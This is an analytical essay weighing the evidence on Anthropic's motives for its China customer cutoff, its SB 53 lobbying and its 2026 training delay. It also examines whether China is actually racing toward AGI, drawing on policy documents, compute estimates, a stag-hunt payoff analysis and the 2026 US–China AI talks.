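Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned customers. Its annualised revenue was a little over $5 billion when it announced the cutoff in September 2025, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%.

A cynic would say the rule cost Anthropic little and was useful to it. That same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that investors had put another $13 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $183 billion, so the company could easily afford to lose some customers. Some of those customers might also have been copying its models. The rule was useful in Washington too, where Chhabra (2025) mentioned it in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* while asking senators for tighter chip controls.

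Protection against copying explains only part of the rule. To stop distillation, Anthropic could have barred only Chinese AI developers, but it also turned away Chinese-owned banks, shops and game studios that would not have competed with it. The sincere reading would be more plausible if most of the lost revenue came from customers like these, and the cynical one if nearly all of it came from AI developers and their affiliates. Anthropic could publish a breakdown of that revenue without naming customers.

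Anthropic's later lobbying is less useful as evidence of its motives. Customers who lost Claude could move to another American model, so a company worried about the Chinese army would want a law that also binds its competitors, but so would a company worried about losing business to those competitors.

### Support for SB 53

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to support California's SB 53. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous.

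Sacks made his accusation of regulatory capture only weeks after Newsom signed the law, which shows that the danger was real. Reid Hoffman, the investor and LinkedIn co-founder, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys", while Elon Musk backed Sacks. Neither opinion is much use as evidence, because Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic and Musk owned a competitor.

A cynical explanation is that SB 53 burdened Anthropic less than its rivals. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so a law requiring one mainly created work for companies without one. Calvin adds that Anthropic was the first company to write an additional, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

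The cynic can also cite Amodei, who told ChinaTalk that when one company behaves much more responsibly than the others, regulators have an incentive to go after the others. He calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example raises standards across the industry, but an economist might describe the same strategy as raising rivals' costs. Both descriptions fit the same events, so SB 53 alone isn't enough to tell which motive was stronger.

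A better test is whether Anthropic supports laws that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's November 2026 essay gives two possible examples. He opposes any weakening of liability law, under which companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and Anthropic has far more money to lose in court than a start-up does. He also wants a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. According to Calvin, Claude already leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, so the wait would interrupt a large part of the company's research.

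But these are positions in an essay, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker on state law than the essay. Amodei now says a federal law should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wording Anthropic's lobbyists give the new Congress in 2027 will be better evidence of what the company wants.

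### The restraint announced in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He then announced several new voluntary measures:

- The company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
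- It had moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models.

The outside evaluators whom Amodei had promised in September had also begun work at Anthropic.

Critics of the September essay had pointed to Anthropic's upcoming share sale, but the sale was over by the time the sequel appeared. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

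Executives still care about the share price. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the essay. On the day Amodei published it, they rose 15.9% to $106.45. If investors were rewarding the delay, it doesn't look like much of a sacrifice. But they might have been buying because of rumours that weekend, mentioned by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

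Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead, also a quarter, making its own AI safe. The delay is therefore a small example of using a lead to be cautious, as the safer-hands argument requires. But it applies only to Anthropic, so other American companies can carry on and the country may not lose any of its lead.

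The delay looks smaller when compared with how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers there suggested other reasons for suspicion. One asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the pause would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. A third, much more sympathetic reader mentioned that OpenAI had lost a similar amount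 of time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic risked less by waiting.

People inside the company could check most of this. The evaluators could ask whether Anthropic's plans had included a November start before it decided on the delay, what it used its chips for in the meantime, and whether the staff who moved to safety work stayed there. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it extended the delay after a competitor had released a better model, the cynical reading would be hard to maintain. Starting on time wouldn't prove much, because the safety work might be finished.

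The 14-day wait is weaker evidence. It is at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. He has a fair reason for the difference, since a company that waited 90 days by itself could fall behind less careful ones. But for the same reason, he gives up much less by asking for the law than he would by acting alone. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

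The wait is also an experiment that Anthropic can end. One of Calvin's complaints is that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei says the changes were necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but that flexibility makes a sacrifice Anthropic has already made better evidence than a promise to make one later.

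Many people who worry about AI safety were unconvinced by Anthropic even before the essay. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

Costly signals are evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still be wrong. The sympathetic LessWrong reader explained why Anthropic might rationally refuse to stop development alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI first and only a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reader offered these numbers as an illustration, but the argument depends on the gap between them. A company's interests are especially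 likely to distort its judgement of how much safer it is than its rivals, and giving up revenue doesn't show that this judgement is correct.

### Defenders with no stake in a laboratory

People who don't work for or invest in AI laboratories provide more useful evidence on whether the argument is true. Mowshowitz, for example, calls the standards Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate" and doubts that its strategy is good for the world on balance (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Yet he supports the three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei wants Congress to pass. He also agrees with Amodei that the United States has ways to restrain China other than racing, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

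He admits that he hasn't read the bills in full, so his support is weak evidence about their details. But it shows that someone can accept the case for chip controls while distrusting the company that lobbies for them.

Scott Alexander and Feith also want America to stay ahead, and their view doesn't depend on Anthropic's success. The former Trump officials who criticised the sale of H20 chips did so even though the decision was made by the president they had served.

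They may have other interests. Former officials like to see their old policies continue, think tanks need donors such as Coefficient Giving, and bloggers need readers. These interests are less direct than owning shares in Anthropic, but a careful reader would still give their views somewhat less weight.

The number of defenders matters less than whether they reached their views independently. Suppose that each of two people is three times as likely to support chip controls if the case for them is sound as if it is not. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the case should become 75% confident after learning that the first person supports it. The second person's support should raise that to 90% if they worked from different evidence, but leave it at 75% if they only repeated the first person's figures. Alexander took his projections of American and Chinese compute from the Institute for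 Progress, so he and the institute should count as one source on that point.

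## Whether China is running the race the argument describes

Many defenders of chip controls, including some with no stake in an AI lab, assume that the United States and China are in a race. In the strong version of this story, Beijing is trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, so that it can dominate other countries permanently. If Beijing isn't trying to do this, critics have a better case that American companies and officials tell the story for other reasons.

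The safer-hands argument could survive even if China isn't racing. Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, so the Chinese state might acquire dangerous AI without having planned to win a race. But Amodei's rule that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead would then look too strict, because a rival that isn't racing is less likely to rush ahead while they pause.

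### Three arguments against the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, attacked the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), though he accepts part of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he lists assumptions behind the strong version, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader can eventually make its lead permanent. He finds it plausible that AI will reach that point, but he disputes the part about China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

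Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI strategy, gave their evidence in a 2025 article for The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made it a national priority. Officials were helping businesses adopt AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies.

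This is good evidence of what the Chinese state was publicly doing in 2025. But the advisers' doubts were about that year's technology, and models such as Mythos may have changed some minds.

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the idea of a race and say little about what China intends. They argue that AI has no finish line, so the leader gains only a temporary advantage unless it conquers its rival or permanently wrecks the rival's research. Rivals also learn from the leader's work. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. On this view, faster American development also speeds up China's.

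Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills that nobody can copy from a research paper. Arbel and Tokson therefore accept that a lasting American lead might come from chips, data centres and electricity, which is close to what Anthropic believes. Anthropic also agrees with them that the race has no finish line. Their article is more damaging to the White House's position than to Anthropic's, because the White House promises in its AI Action Plan to win this race as America won the space race.

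The May 2026 article is less persuasive about AI that improves itself. It argues that such AI probably wouldn't give the leader a lasting advantage, because returns usually diminish and hardware would limit progress. Claude's role in Anthropic's own research and the company's faster progress make a lasting lead harder to rule out now than when the article came out, though faster progress doesn't guarantee a permanent lead.

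In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that racing would be dangerous for the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. China might win. The race might also start a war, since a nuclear power that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage could attack first. Taiwan increases the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. The winner might also lose control of what it has built, which they consider potentially the worst danger. This could happen to either country, and racing would leave its government less time to prevent it.

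They write that China does not "yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they note that the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons are absent. A well-hidden program would look the same from outside, but Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and a government that wanted a monopoly on superintelligence would probably have stopped them.

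These works give less independent support than their number suggests. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim about who built the narrative, and the Transformer article draws on a study he co-wrote. Arbel and Tokson offer almost no evidence about Beijing's aims. The evidence on that question comes mainly from one line of research, which several China specialists support.

### Beijing's plans and Chinese investment

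Transformer calls the AI+ Initiative China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, and finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative aims to get industries across the economy to use AI, mainly to raise growth and ease demographic problems. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which suggests a technology that makes a country richer over decades rather than a weapon that decides a contest in months.

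In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That is a weak commitment, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the planners may not have meant AGI in OpenAI's sense. China's leading scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to the subject, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A government with advisers like these has less reason to put all its resources into ever larger language models.

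Such plans matter in China because local officials use them to decide what to fund. A secret military programme would not appear in them. But a serious attempt to reach AGI by current methods would need enormous numbers of chips in one place, and the state has made no concerted effort to pool the computing power that Chinese companies own.

China is also plainly spending far less on AI than the United States. Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI companies, raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts American technology companies' commitments to AI infrastructure at more than $800 billion a year. The comparison with Zhipu exaggerates the difference, because larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of their own revenue.

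### Evidence that China is racing

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* recounts a talk by a Chinese university expert who described hundreds of smaller companies competing to make AI that is useful now, especially in robots. The account was meant to counter the race narrative, but it also describes the big Chinese companies as pursuing AGI.

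Critics of the narrative can't dismiss these statements as merely corporate, even though talk of AGI helps executives attract investors and engineers in both China and California. The American race to AGI is also between companies. Anyone who says that China isn't racing because its government has no Manhattan Project for AGI would have to say the same about the United States. The two countries differ in how much their companies spend and in how their governments talk. DeepSeek isn't even clearly separate from the state, since the government was reportedly among the investors in its planned fundraising.

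China also has an official goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Its State Council set the goal in 2017, in the plan that first alarmed American defence circles. The plan is good evidence that China is competing in AI. But many governments want to lead an important industry, and China set this goal five years before ChatGPT, when few officials anywhere were thinking about superintelligence.

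Military purchases are harder to interpret. Anthropic's May paper pointed out that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies can put a new model to work faster than the Pentagon, where certification for classified work can take more than a year. If so, China could gain a military advantage with somewhat weaker models, which should worry supporters of the safer-hands argument. But an army would buy such tools whether it saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or as the key to world domination. Military funding for a giant training run, or army control of a frontier laboratory, would be much better evidence of the second view.

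### What the compute gap shows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies more than a million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

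A country's computing power depends on what it can get as well as on what it wants, so China could be trying to compete and still fall behind. The United States has spent four years making chips hard for China to get, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

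Chinese developers would like more of these chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep training models on Western chips whenever they can, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. The 7% figure is therefore weak evidence about China's ambition, since it is as consistent with a China that is racing but short of chips as with one that isn't racing.

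The choices Beijing was free to make are more informative. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, China's government required its companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin observes that Beijing was slowing its own laboratories. If Beijing had expected the next two years to decide who ruled the world, it would surely have taken every chip on offer.

Another explanation is that Beijing was protecting Huawei's market so that China would one day need no American chips. A government would do this if it expected a long competition and could accept losing some months at the start. That behavior is hard to reconcile with the strong narrative, in which months may be decisive. The evidence as a whole fits a China whose companies want AGI and whose government wants economic and military strength, but which has not staked its future on reaching superintelligence first. Beijing could change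 its mind, and outsiders might not learn of it for some time.

### How a false narrative could make itself true

Arbel and Tokson call the race narrative a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. The narrative could set off the security dilemma that Current Affairs accused Amodei of ignoring, and draw both governments into a race that was at first only rhetoric.

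In the stag hunt, a game theory model based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think competition over AI is more like this game than a race.

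Suppose each country can either hold back on the most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The numbers below are illustrative, with the American payoff first and the Chinese second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both hold back, neither can do better by changing course alone, since racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, neither can do better alone either, because holding back would lower its payoff from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are stable, and what each country does depends on what it expects from the other. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. The expected payoffs are then:

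- holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A country can sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race because it is only 60% sure the other side will hold back.

Suppose Beijing is at first 80% confident that Washington will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.2 to Beijing and racing 2.8, so it holds back. If American leaders then announce that they are in a race for global dominance, and Beijing's confidence falls to 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so China races even though its goals haven't changed. Americans who had said all along that China was racing would now be right, and could reasonably take this as proof that they had been right from the start.

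The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If its rival races, the country still gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, however much the countries trust each other, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. In this game, the prisoner's dilemma, the race narrative would do less harm because both countries would race anyway.

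The whole dispute therefore depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive military advantage, which would justify a value of 5 or much more. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are brief, or Rendall and colleagues are right that the winner may lose control of its own AI, 3 is closer and might even be too high. Babic and Wong argue that AI isn't a prize that only one side can have, since anyone can run a downloaded DeepSeek model without depriving anyone else. That is true of the software but not of military superiority, which only one of the two countries can have.

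Graylin also uses the stag hunt, but makes superintelligence the stag. He argues that the United States is hunting it alone and will catch nothing, while China collects rabbits by putting AI to work in factories and hospitals. This assumes that neither country can build superintelligence without the other's help, which nobody has shown. He is more convincing when he says that the two countries play many rounds and can watch each other's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can reward restraint and punish cheating, so cooperation can last. But cooperation breaks down if one round could end the game, as believers in a decisive advantage expect.

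The narrative could also change how Beijing judges the payoffs. If American officials and executives keep saying that whoever gets there first will rule the world, Chinese leaders may come to believe it and replace their 3 with a 5. Reassurance about American intentions would then no longer help. A little evidence suggests that the rhetoric already affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

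However, American actions are probably a bigger cause than American rhetoric. Chinese leaders can see the chip controls and the American data centres, and would draw conclusions from them even if no American used the word "race". Toning down the rhetoric without changing anything else would reassure them only slightly.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the countries share methods for keeping AI under control, which makes sense whichever game they are in. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This helped the United States too, because a Soviet weapon in the wrong hands would have threatened Americans.

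### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, on the eve of the second meeting, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that neither side had signed anything.

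That meeting, in Washington in late September, produced slightly more. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name doesn't mean they are about the superintelligence the countries are supposedly racing to build. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, and the Chinese announcement called the talks the AI dialogue.

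In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

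The friendly words came days after Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) adds that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) also describes the chip disputes as unresolved.

Xi's appeal for restraint and Trump's refusal give the critics only weak support, because a country might make such an appeal whether it meant to hold back or secretly planned to race. In the stag hunt, a country that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it has every reason to speak warmly of cooperation. The trailing side has a further motive, because any limit on the most advanced models would bind the leader first.

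Observers could tell the two apart if either government gave up something it valued. For instance, it could limit the size of its companies' training runs and let the other's inspectors check. Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 requires a company in either country to train a smaller model or wait before releasing one. Keeping humans involved in military decisions is a restriction if armies comply, but neither side has offered a way to verify that they do.

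The incident channel is somewhat better evidence of how the two governments see their situation. A government in an all-or-nothing race would be reluctant to use it, because that would mean admitting to a rival that something had gone wrong. Whether either government promptly reports its first serious accident will be better evidence than the agreement to create the channel.
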